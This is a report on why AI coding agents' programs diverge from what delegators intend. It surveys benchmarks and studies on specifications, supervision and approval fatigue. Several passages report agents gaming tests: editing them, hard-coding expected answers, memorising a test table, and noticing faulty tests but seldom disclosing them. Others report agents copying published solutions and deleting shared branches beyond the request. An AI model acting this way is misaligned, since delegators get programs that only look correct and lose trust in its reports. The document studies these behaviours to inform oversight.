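A program can pass its tests without serving the purpose behind them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features. For a database, the visible tests might select, join and group records in separate queries, and a hidden test would do all three in one query. The written specification already required the features to work together, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

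The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, where Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and larger programs tended to have bigger ones. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks of over 25,000 lines. One agent that had to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

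Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its goal. The table is a clear example, but many other failures may be ordinary bugs in how the features work together. Either way, a delegator who looked only at the visible results would have accepted the program.

### When a test contradicts the instructions

Fitting a program to the tests is easier to detect when no correct program can pass them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. Agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passed must have broken these instructions.

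GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong test, but only 2.9% of a set of smaller problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others made the program recognise the test's input and return the expected answer, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal.

The wording of the instructions could make a large difference. On versions of the smaller problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strict one. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the strict prompt lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents flag the problem and stop lowered GPT-5's rate to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated fitting code to them, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

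Newer models differ widely in how often they fit their code to a wrong test. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) evaluated models on 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never fitted their code to the wrong test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used a different set of tasks with one wrong test and reported rates of 43% for Sonnet 5.5 and 6% for Opus 5.5, so a model that never fits its code to a wrong test on one benchmark may still do so on another.

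Ozer and Nti's instructions were contradictory. They told agents to implement the specification, but also said the task would be accepted only when all the tests passed. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of seven models fitted its code to the wrong test in 280 attempts. Much of the earlier behaviour may therefore have occurred because the instructions did not say which took priority, and the models favoured the tests.

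However, agents sometimes break even a clear rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, explicitly forbade agents to fit their code to a faulty test. Working alone, GPT-5.6-Luna still did so in 7% of cases, and in 44% when the instructions also mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule.

These experiments assume that the written specification is right and the test is wrong. In a real project, the test may be the correct one, for example if the team changed its mind and updated only the test. The SWE-bench audits also found tests for requirements that weren't in the description. An agent that can't tell whether the specification or the test reflects the delegator's intent should report the conflict rather than silently follow one that may be wrong.

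### Proved programs with faulty specifications

A proof covers every permitted input, so it rules out code that merely fits a few examples. But a weak specification is easy to satisfy. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. An AI-written specification for this function passed verification, although it required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. A program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would meet that specification. The verifier also accepted an empty specification, which every program meets.

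The risk is greater when a model writes the specification after seeing the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a problem description and a program that might not solve it. For 903 wrong programs, only about a quarter of the specifications were valid and matched the description. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify many of the more complex specifications.

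With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the wrong programs passed verification. In 27 cases the specification had copied the program's faulty behaviour, and in the other six it was too weak to expose the fault. False approvals were uncommon, but a failed verification was weak evidence that a program was wrong, since only 126 of 500 correct programs passed. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, 183 of the correct programs passed. A specification that follows the code is easier to prove, but it provides no independent evidence of what the delegator wanted.

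Experts also make mistakes in formal specifications. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes one in libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. Libcrux implements ML-KEM, an encryption standard that compresses and decompresses numbers. A program can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing. The formal specification for decompression added 1664, the constant for compression, so at one setting it turned 0 into 832, where the standard requires 0.

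The library's code was correct. Nobody noticed the mismatch for about 18 months because the project's build was set to accept the proof linking the code to the specification without checking it, yet the documentation listed that part as verified. This is one side's account of a bitter public dispute, and Cryspen had previously stated that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software argues that even completed proofs would have tied the code to the wrong definition. But correct code can't meet an incorrect definition, so a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the error. An error shared by the code and the specification is more dangerous, as with GPT-4's "remove duplicates".

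Other faults lie in parts that nobody specified. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in the language Lean. One of the main theorems establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post on kirancodes.me, describes using a Claude agent to attack the program with over 105 million test runs.

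The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is a strong result for a compression program. But it could crash lean-zip with a 156-byte file whose header gave the length of the contents as several exabytes. The code that reads those headers had no specification, so no proof covered it. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

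### What a proof can't check

A proof checker compares two formal texts, the program and the specification, but the delegator's intent isn't a formal text. Writing that intent down more precisely produces another specification, and someone still has to judge whether it is right. Lahiri therefore argues that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches its user's intent. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) adds that a specification with no syntax or type errors may still not match what the user meant.

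The delegator can end this regress by judging examples. A tool could run the shared-elements specification on two short lists, show that it accepts [4] as well as [4,5], and ask whether it should accept [4]. The altered outputs in Lahiri's completeness measure could supply such examples, since any that the specification accepts may reveal a weakness. Once the specification is corrected, it can be used to check every later version of the program. Moving divergence into the specification then helps, because the delegator can correct it there once.

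Having another AI model review the specification is a weaker check than running it on examples. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running specifications on examples exposed errors that an AI judge had missed. A single example, decompressing 0, would also have exposed the error in libcrux to anyone who knew that the result should be 0, not 832.

Examples miss the same cases that a demonstration of the finished program misses. A delegator who tested lean-zip on ordinary files would have seen it return every one intact, and would have had no reason to ask about a file whose stated size is false.

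## How divergence varies with competence and with the kind of task

Someone who has worked with file formats might think to test lean-zip on a file with a false size, even if most delegators would not. How often a program diverges from intent therefore depends on what the people and models involved have learned.

Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that totals each month's sales. Skill at carrying out instructions lets the collaborator add up the orders correctly, but it doesn't settle what the request leaves out. Knowledge of the field settles questions that have a usual answer, such as whether to subtract refunds. The collaborator also needs to know that this owner's month ends on the last Friday, which they might learn from old reports or from the owner, but not from general training.

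A more capable model usually has more skill and knows more about the field. It may also search the project better, and so learn about the owner's month if the old reports are there. If they aren't, its only advantage is that it may be more likely to notice the gap and ask.

### Whether more capable models diverge less

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents the kind of short request that an experienced engineer might get from a colleague. Its 100 tasks come from changes that developers made to 12 open-source projects, and its median instruction is 31% as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

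The tests can check an unstated requirement in two situations. The first is when the project consistently follows a practice that affects how the software works, such as using the existing login system. The second is when good practice allows no defensible alternative. For example, a program that could return 20 million items at once has to limit or divide its output. A model can therefore meet the requirements by using general knowledge and examining the project carefully, without knowing anything else about the delegator.

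The table gives results from Snorkel AI's leaderboard in late November 2026, with each company's models in order of release. A solution works if it passes all the behavioural tests. To meet the quality standard, it must also fit the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary code and not be much worse than an expert's solution. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Solution works | Also meets the quality standard | Share of working solutions that meet it |
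|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |

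Newer models clearly do better on short requests, but part of the improvement must come from fewer bugs. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is more informative because the two models produced working solutions about equally often, but far more of Opus 4.8's met the quality standard, which mostly covers things the request leaves out. The share meeting that standard has not risen steadily since then.

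Small differences in the table could be chance, because there are only 100 tasks, and the models also ran at different effort settings. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the quality of the code. Newer models more often recognise that they are being tested, and some look for the original solution. Snorkel AI blocks access to GitHub, but an agent can install a published version of the project and copy the code from it, and the result would look like a well-inferred solution.

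Comparing the same model's results with full and incomplete instructions gives a better idea of how much the missing information matters. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models on 378 small Python problems and on versions rewritten to be ambiguous. The success rate on a single attempt fell by 36 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38 for Qwen3-32B and 39 for GPT-4.1-mini. Sonnet was a much stronger coding model in general, but its success rate fell almost as much as the others'.

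One of the original problems, which asked for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, was already ambiguous. Sonnet consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the tests required the largest whole number, which a stronger programmer would have no better way to guess. On a second set of problems, whose descriptions include example inputs and outputs, incomplete wording lowered success by only 5 to 13 points.

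Richter and Papadakis also had each model write ten programs per problem. In 23 to 55% of the Python problems with faulty descriptions, depending on the model and the kind of fault, all ten programs behaved identically on the tests and were wrong. The earlier DevIntent results were consistent with this.

The models that do best with complete instructions may not do best with incomplete ones. In the AM-Bench experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions. With incomplete instructions, they averaged 17.0% and 13.6%, behind GLM-5.3 and two DeepSeek models. Both had stopped to ask questions that nobody answered, but this doesn't seem to explain their lower rank, because the order stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated how each model would have done with answers. All five models failed every task in which the instructions left out a constraint.

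These results fit those from the brain-scan and device-control benchmarks described earlier. A more capable collaborator therefore diverges less when the missing requirement is conventional or the project contains evidence of it, but has little advantage when the requirement is one delegator's particular choice.

### What a competent delegator adds

Capable delegators can supply more of the missing information. In the four-company study, the cheapest project relied heavily on an experienced client. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this on a much larger scale, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

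A Claude model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions, and these can easily lead to divergence if the user doesn't notice them.

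The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, regardless of job title, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the unusual case it gets wrong.

A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. A session counted as in trouble if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic adjusted the figures for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

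| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success in 15% of them, compared with 4% for novices. A typical expert prompt also led to about 12 actions by Claude, while a typical novice prompt led to about five.

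Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group, and managers were slightly ahead of it. Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted, and this confirmation counts as evidence of success.

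The link between expertise and success is partly built into how expertise was rated. One of the three signs of expertise was how precisely the user worded their directions, so the rating partly measures how precise the specification was. Another was what the user asked Claude to verify, and such requests can produce the passing tests that count as evidence of success. The third was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, which may depend on how well the session was going. Adjusting for the kind of task doesn't remove any of these connections.

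An experiment can separate the effect of what users write from the effect of who they are. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote and revised Python programs with a language model under three levels of explicitness. Adding light structure to the specification reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. Failures fell by 47.2% when participants had to state constraints, things the program must not do, unusual cases, rules for breaking ties and how to handle errors. The biggest improvements were in requirements that people usually leave implicit.

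Part of what looks like expertise in Anthropic's data may therefore be a habit of writing such things down. A novice could copy that habit from a checklist, but may still not know what to write, such as which tie-breaking rule the business needs.

More explicit specifications had a drawback in the experiment. After the requirements changed, more of the resulting programs lost some previously correct behaviour, although each lost less. The participants also judged their code more cautiously, even though it was better. Writing out the unusual cases may have reminded them how much could go wrong.

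Verified success is also an imperfect measure of whether a program does what the delegator intended. A user can save code to a project without noticing how the agent filled a gap in the specification. Novices probably do this more often, so the real difference between novices and experts may be larger than the table suggests. The comparison of occupations has the same problem, since an accountant can see that a total is wrong but may not notice a security flaw. The small difference between occupations is therefore good evidence that people outside software can get working programs, but only weak evidence that their programs are equally sound.

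### Repairing code and building from nothing

The kind of task affects how much depends on each gap in the specification and how soon anyone notices the gap. When an agent repairs an existing program, the surrounding code settles most of the choices. Misreading the request usually affects only one function, and the person who reported the bug can check whether it is fixed.

SWE-bench Verified understates how hard such repairs are. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's selection process favoured clearly written reports with well-defined solutions, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the fixes in under an hour. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles vague reports well.

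Even after a successful repair, the agent's report may leave out choices the delegator would want to know about. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested this on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by asking questions about the state of the work. An AI reader with only the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly, while the agent answered 93.6% correctly. At the end of the 30 successful repairs, the difference was still 34.8 percentage points. The same model wrote the questions and did much of the grading, which may have favoured details such as exact names. Still, a delegator who wants to know how the agent handled a particular case should ask it rather than rely on the summary.

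A new project has no surrounding code to settle choices the request leaves open, and later parts depend on earlier ones. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages without seeing the originals. Each agent received a short request, which was condensed from a detailed requirements document based on the project's known behaviour. The requests averaged 276 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 6,764 for the full documents. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user answered only from prepared records. Hidden tests compared the new program's outputs with the original's and allowed any internal design.

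Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests, 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 37.2%. None of the six models passed every test on more than 13 of the 480 projects. Opus passed 48.5% of the tests based on examples it could have obtained by asking, but only 35.5% of those added for boundary values and other difficult cases. A delegator who tried only the typical examples would overestimate how well the program matched the original.

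Programs that passed similar numbers of tests could also differ greatly in design. Opus's programs averaged almost ten times as many lines as the originals, while GPT-5.5's averaged about one and a half times as many. The request included little about design, and a delegator would notice the difference mainly when someone had to maintain the code.

Models that uncovered more requirements did not always write better programs. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Opus 69.6%, but Opus passed slightly more tests. On a smaller set of 50 projects, the researchers added every prepared answer to the short request, so agents did not need to ask questions. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original document, which presented the same requirements in a coherent order.

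Ready-to-run examples helped much more. When Peng and colleagues put example tests in the project folder, GLM-5.1's pass rate on those 50 projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. They attribute the gain to the agent being able to run the examples immediately, since it could have got the same ones by asking. But an agent that has to ask may not get them all, so some of the gain probably came from the extra information. Either way, a delegator starting a new project has good reason to supply a few inputs with their expected outputs.

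### Analysing data and drawing charts

Divergence from intent is harder to notice in data analysis, as in TiGanEval's research tasks, because a program that answers the wrong question can still run perfectly. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested one source of divergence by hiding what a model of the data was supposed to predict.

One of their 51 tasks was to predict demand for shared bicycles from a table with a column named `count`. The researchers renamed the column `val_1` and added a decoy, `val_2`, containing the same values in a different order. They designed the decoy to be about as predictable as the real column. They also changed the instruction from "predict count" to "predict value". An agent couldn't work out which column was right, so it could only guess or point out the ambiguity.

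Across five models, agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the tasks. They flagged the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers, even though some had recognised it while working. Capability made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong column more often than the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano (63% against 47%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so slightly less often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (39% against 43%).

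When the agents could ask one question before starting, the rate of wrong choices fell to between 2 and 24%. The simulated user always answered correctly, and real tables seldom contain such a carefully matched decoy, so the error rates and the improvement would not carry over directly to ordinary work. But a table with both "order date" and "payment date" presents a similar choice, and a forecast based on the wrong date would look as convincing as one based on the right date.

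In another 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues left the column clear but removed the measure for scoring the predictions. This matters because one measure may reward accurate probabilities and another only yes-or-no answers. Between 5 and 18% of the submissions were designed for the wrong measure. Another 8 to 49% were not real attempts; for example, some gave the same prediction for every case.

The researchers count both empty submissions and submissions aimed at the wrong measure as silent failures caused by the gap, but many of the empty ones probably had another cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro made empty submissions in 33% of the tasks whether or not it could ask about the measure, and GPT-5.4 Nano's rate fell only from 49% to 46% when it could ask. Submissions aimed at the wrong measure nearly disappeared when agents could ask.

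Delegators usually notice divergence from their intent much sooner when the task is to make a chart, because they can look at the result. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia et al., 2025) examined 155 chart requests from a collection based on questions that programmers had asked online. It found ambiguity in 57% of the requests, even though the collection's makers had tried to remove it. Almost three quarters of the ambiguous requests left out a detail such as a colour, marker size or label position. Others used words with several meanings. For example, "a full line" between two points could mean a solid line that ends at the points or one that continues across the whole chart.

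GPT-4o passed the tests on 68.4% of attempts when it worked from the request alone. With the best style of conversation, it passed on 79.4% if the simulated user could see the correct code and 75.2% if the user could see only the finished chart. The 75.2% figure is probably more realistic, because a user with the code can reveal the answer. With requests rewritten to be unambiguous, GPT-4o passed on 87.7%. A conversation style built around finding the question behind each request did worse than no conversation.

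Gaps in the specification of a chart's appearance are mostly harmless, since someone who wanted blue and sees red can ask for blue. The choice of data behind a chart is less visible. If the program drops customers with missing ages before it draws an age chart, the chart looks normal, and the delegator would have to compare a few numbers with the original table to discover the omission.

### Senior-level work and operations

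The short requests in Senior SWE-Bench leave both design choices and safeguards open. One task is based on a change to Harbor, a program for testing AI agents. The new feature had to let one test run several steps in order. The feature's original developer put the steps in a folder named `steps`, but Snorkel AI's tests also accept other names because nothing depends on the name.

Another unstated requirement was a check at each step that its setup had worked. Each step can change the environment in which the next one runs, so without the check, setup could fail unnoticed and ruin an expensive run. Even someone who knows the project well can miss such a requirement. The original developer did, and Harbor's maintainer caught the omission in review.

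For about half of the tasks, no model had met the full quality standard by July 2026. On most of those tasks, at least one model had passed the behavioural tests, so a delegator who only tried the program might have been satisfied. When Snorkel AI provided extra guidance, at least one agent solved all but about five of the tasks. The guidance included hints about how to do the work as well as what was needed, so this result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from divergence.

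In operations work, such as changing the settings of live servers, a mistake may show immediately, but only after it has done damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents acted on the wrong system mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Signs that an action could affect many systems had little influence on their behaviour, so a delegator can't rely on an agent to be more careful when more is at stake.

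None of these studies compared how much effort different checks take, so the last column below is a judgement based on what each gap affects and when it becomes noticeable.

| Type of task | Typical gap | Cheapest way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing an issue | What should happen in cases the report doesn't mention | Reproduce the fault, then ask the agent how it handled one related case |
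| Building from nothing | Input and output formats, and unusual cases | Run a few examples with known outputs, including an invalid input |
| Analysing data | Which quantity to predict or measure, and how to score the result | Have the agent state both in one sentence before it starts |
| Drawing a chart | Colours, labels and positions, or which records to include | Look at the chart and compare one value with the original table |
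| Senior-level work from a short goal | Project conventions and safeguards against rare failures | Have someone who knows the project review the design |
| Operations | Which system to change, and how far the change should reach | Have the agent list every target before it changes anything |

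## What control costs in speed

All of these checks take the delegator's time, as do writing a specification, answering questions and having mistakes corrected. Supervising every step may take more time than the program is worth, but a delegator who supervises nothing may lose the time saved to later corrections, or may never find out what needed correcting.

### Adding up the delegator's time

A simple model of the trade-off adds four amounts:

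total time = specifying + answering questions + reviewing + rework

It counts only the delegator's time, because they can do something else while the collaborator works. Spending more time on the first three usually reduces rework, but not always by enough to justify the time.

Suppose the manager of a clinic wants a web page where patients can book appointments. The request leaves several choices open, such as whether a patient can hold two bookings at once. Under tight control, the manager writes a detailed plan and approves each of the agent's ten steps. With periodic checks, the manager writes a shorter specification and reviews the agent's plan, a half-finished version and the final page. Under full delegation, the manager writes a short request and glances at the result. The numbers are invented.

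| Minutes of the manager's time | Tight control | Periodic checks | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Answering questions | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reviewing | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Rework | 1 wrong choice × 5 = 5 | 2 wrong choices × 15 = 30 | 3 wrong choices × 30 = 90 |
| Total | 115 | 85 | 105 |

A wrong choice takes less time to correct under tight control because the agent hasn't yet built anything on top of it.

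Periodic checks are fastest here, but that depends on how much time goes to rework. If a better agent makes half as many wrong choices, the totals become about 113 minutes for tight control, 70 for periodic checks and 60 for full delegation, so full delegation is fastest. If each correction takes three times as long, perhaps because the database already contains real bookings, the totals are 125, 145 and 285 minutes, and tight control is fastest. If the rework in every column is multiplied by the same number, full delegation is fastest when that number is below about 0.67, and tight control when it is above 2.2.

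These totals assume that the manager finds every wrong choice. If the manager looks quickly at the fully delegated page and finds only one of the three, rework falls from 90 minutes to 30 and the total falls to 45. Two of the agent's choices still differ from what the manager wanted, but full delegation now seems by far the fastest. A study that measures only time, or only the amount of code, can't distinguish this from a real saving.

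### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar choice in companies, where a boss can make a decision or leave it to a subordinate who knows more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. If a boss approves a proposal without having had time to study it, the subordinate has in effect made the decision. Giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but costs the boss some control. Subordinates also gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent, even if the formal rules stay the same.

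A delegator who has to approve an agent's every command has formal authority over all of them, but the agent has the real authority if the delegator clicks "approve" without reading. The benefit of greater initiative may not apply to AI, however. A person whose boss keeps overruling them may stop looking for better ideas, but there is no obvious reason to expect this of an AI agent. Detailed instructions can still make an agent explore less, as the plan mode in the TiGanEval experiment seems to have done.

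*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares handing a decision to a subordinate with asking the subordinate for advice and then deciding. A subordinate who wants something slightly different has a reason to slant the advice, and a boss who knows this can't rely on its details. Dessein shows that the boss does better by handing over the decision unless their goals conflict too much relative to the boss's uncertainty.

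For example, suppose a program has to wait a certain number of seconds before giving up on a slow connection. The boss knows only that the right number is somewhere between 0 and 100. A programmer knows the number exactly, but would prefer to wait 10 seconds longer than that. The boss has three options:

- **Hand over the decision.** The programmer adds 10 seconds, so the error is always 10.
- **Ask for advice.** The programmer would exaggerate any exact figure, and can credibly say only whether the right number is below or above 30. The boss picks the middle of the range, 15 or 65, and the typical error is about 18. (The dividing line is 30 because a programmer who knows the number is 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.)
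- **Decide alone.** The boss picks 50, and the typical error is about 29.

Letting the programmer decide is best unless the programmer wants to add about 29 seconds or more. But if the boss already knows that the right number is between 45 and 55 seconds, picking 50 gives a typical error of only about 3 seconds, so the boss should keep the decision.

This theory fits coding agents only partly, because it assumes that the subordinate slants advice on purpose. An agent that has misunderstood a request usually has no reason to give a misleading answer about it, so asking it should work better than in Dessein's model, and the main drawback is the time it takes. The theory fits better when training has rewarded an agent for something the delegator doesn't want, such as passing a faulty test. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, for example, some models noticed the faulty test but seldom disclosed it.

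Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a reason not to require approval for every ordinary choice. It is a weaker argument against a veto over deleting a database, where one mistake can do more harm than many approvals would.

### The case for small steps

Many professional programmers nevertheless keep tight control. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. In a typical session, the agent carried out an average of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Another developer, who wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4, described the feature in the prompt,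 listed three steps, and told the agent to do only the first.

The developers had practical reasons for working this way. Many were building software that other people depended on, with requirements already settled. They had knowledge of the code that the agent lacked, so handing over a large task led to frustrating rounds of correction. Eight of the 13 said that agents might do more than asked, such as rewriting whole sections or installing packages the project didn't need. In the survey, 28 people described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two described them as unsuitable. Only two considered them suitable for business rules and other work that needs knowledge of the field, while 15 considered them unsuitable.

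The developers supervised the agent differently depending on their expertise. Nine working in their own field reviewed every code change. Three working outside their field watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, but didn't necessarily read the code. People who know less may therefore have to rely on the kind of demonstration that misses hidden faults.

Small steps fit the total-time model, since they catch a wrong choice before later work depends on it. But Huang and colleagues didn't test whether control made the developers faster or their programs closer to what they wanted. The developers might have finished sooner with fewer checks. They also used 2025 models, which made more mistakes than current ones.

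Another argument for small steps is that they help the delegator understand the program. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when people later had to extend the program without an agent. This fits Peter Naur's view that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding. Such understanding matters less to a delegator who will always have an agent available, but they still need enough of it to judge the agent's proposals.

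### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

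Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they found annoying. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervised the agent.

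Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons, which a Claude model classified from a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
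| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of Claude's stops therefore concerned a choice of approach or an unclear request, the kinds of stops that a gap in the specification would cause. Among the interruptions, those that supplied missing context or corrections are the most similar, but they also include bug reports. The SWE-chat developers seem to have objected far more often, in about half their messages, but that figure includes complaints about work the agent had already finished.

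None of this shows how often the finished programs diverged from intent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An interruption shows that a user noticed a problem, so a rise in interruptions could mean either more problems or better supervision.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Approving each action gives a delegator control only if they consider what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most were probably harmless, so the high rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers doing coding work each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier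 requests.

Approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading, is a serious problem for tight control. In the clinic example, ten approvals would take the same hour of the manager's time but might catch almost nothing. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. That difference does not explain the decline over a session as easily.

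Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual approval requests. A plan is more likely than a single command to contain choices that a delegator can recognise and have an opinion about. This favours a few checks at points where the delegator has something to decide. However, people may reject a plan that matches their request because they have since thought of something better, so the rejection rate doesn't measure divergence.

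In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. In this mode, a second AI model decides whether a risky action can go ahead. It blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it let 11% of those commands through and would like more independent confirmation of its safety.

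Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier uses the user's messages and the agent's commands to judge what the user has authorised. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a wrong decision. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode would block this because the request is vague and the deletion is hard to reverse.

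The classifier can also misinterpret a vague request. In an early test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history.

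Auto mode also does little about ordinary divergence, because it lets agents edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. An agent that keeps one copy of each repeated number, when the delegator wanted all copies deleted, would never trigger the classifier. The delegator can review such edits later, but auto mode doesn't prompt them to.

### The case for letting agents run

If people approve nearly everything, asking them less often loses little control and saves a lot of time. The agent can work for an hour without stopping, and the delegator can do something else or supervise several agents at once. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Customers chose whether to adopt it, so those with more work for agents may have been more likely to switch. An increase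 in pull requests also isn't evidence that each one did what someone intended.

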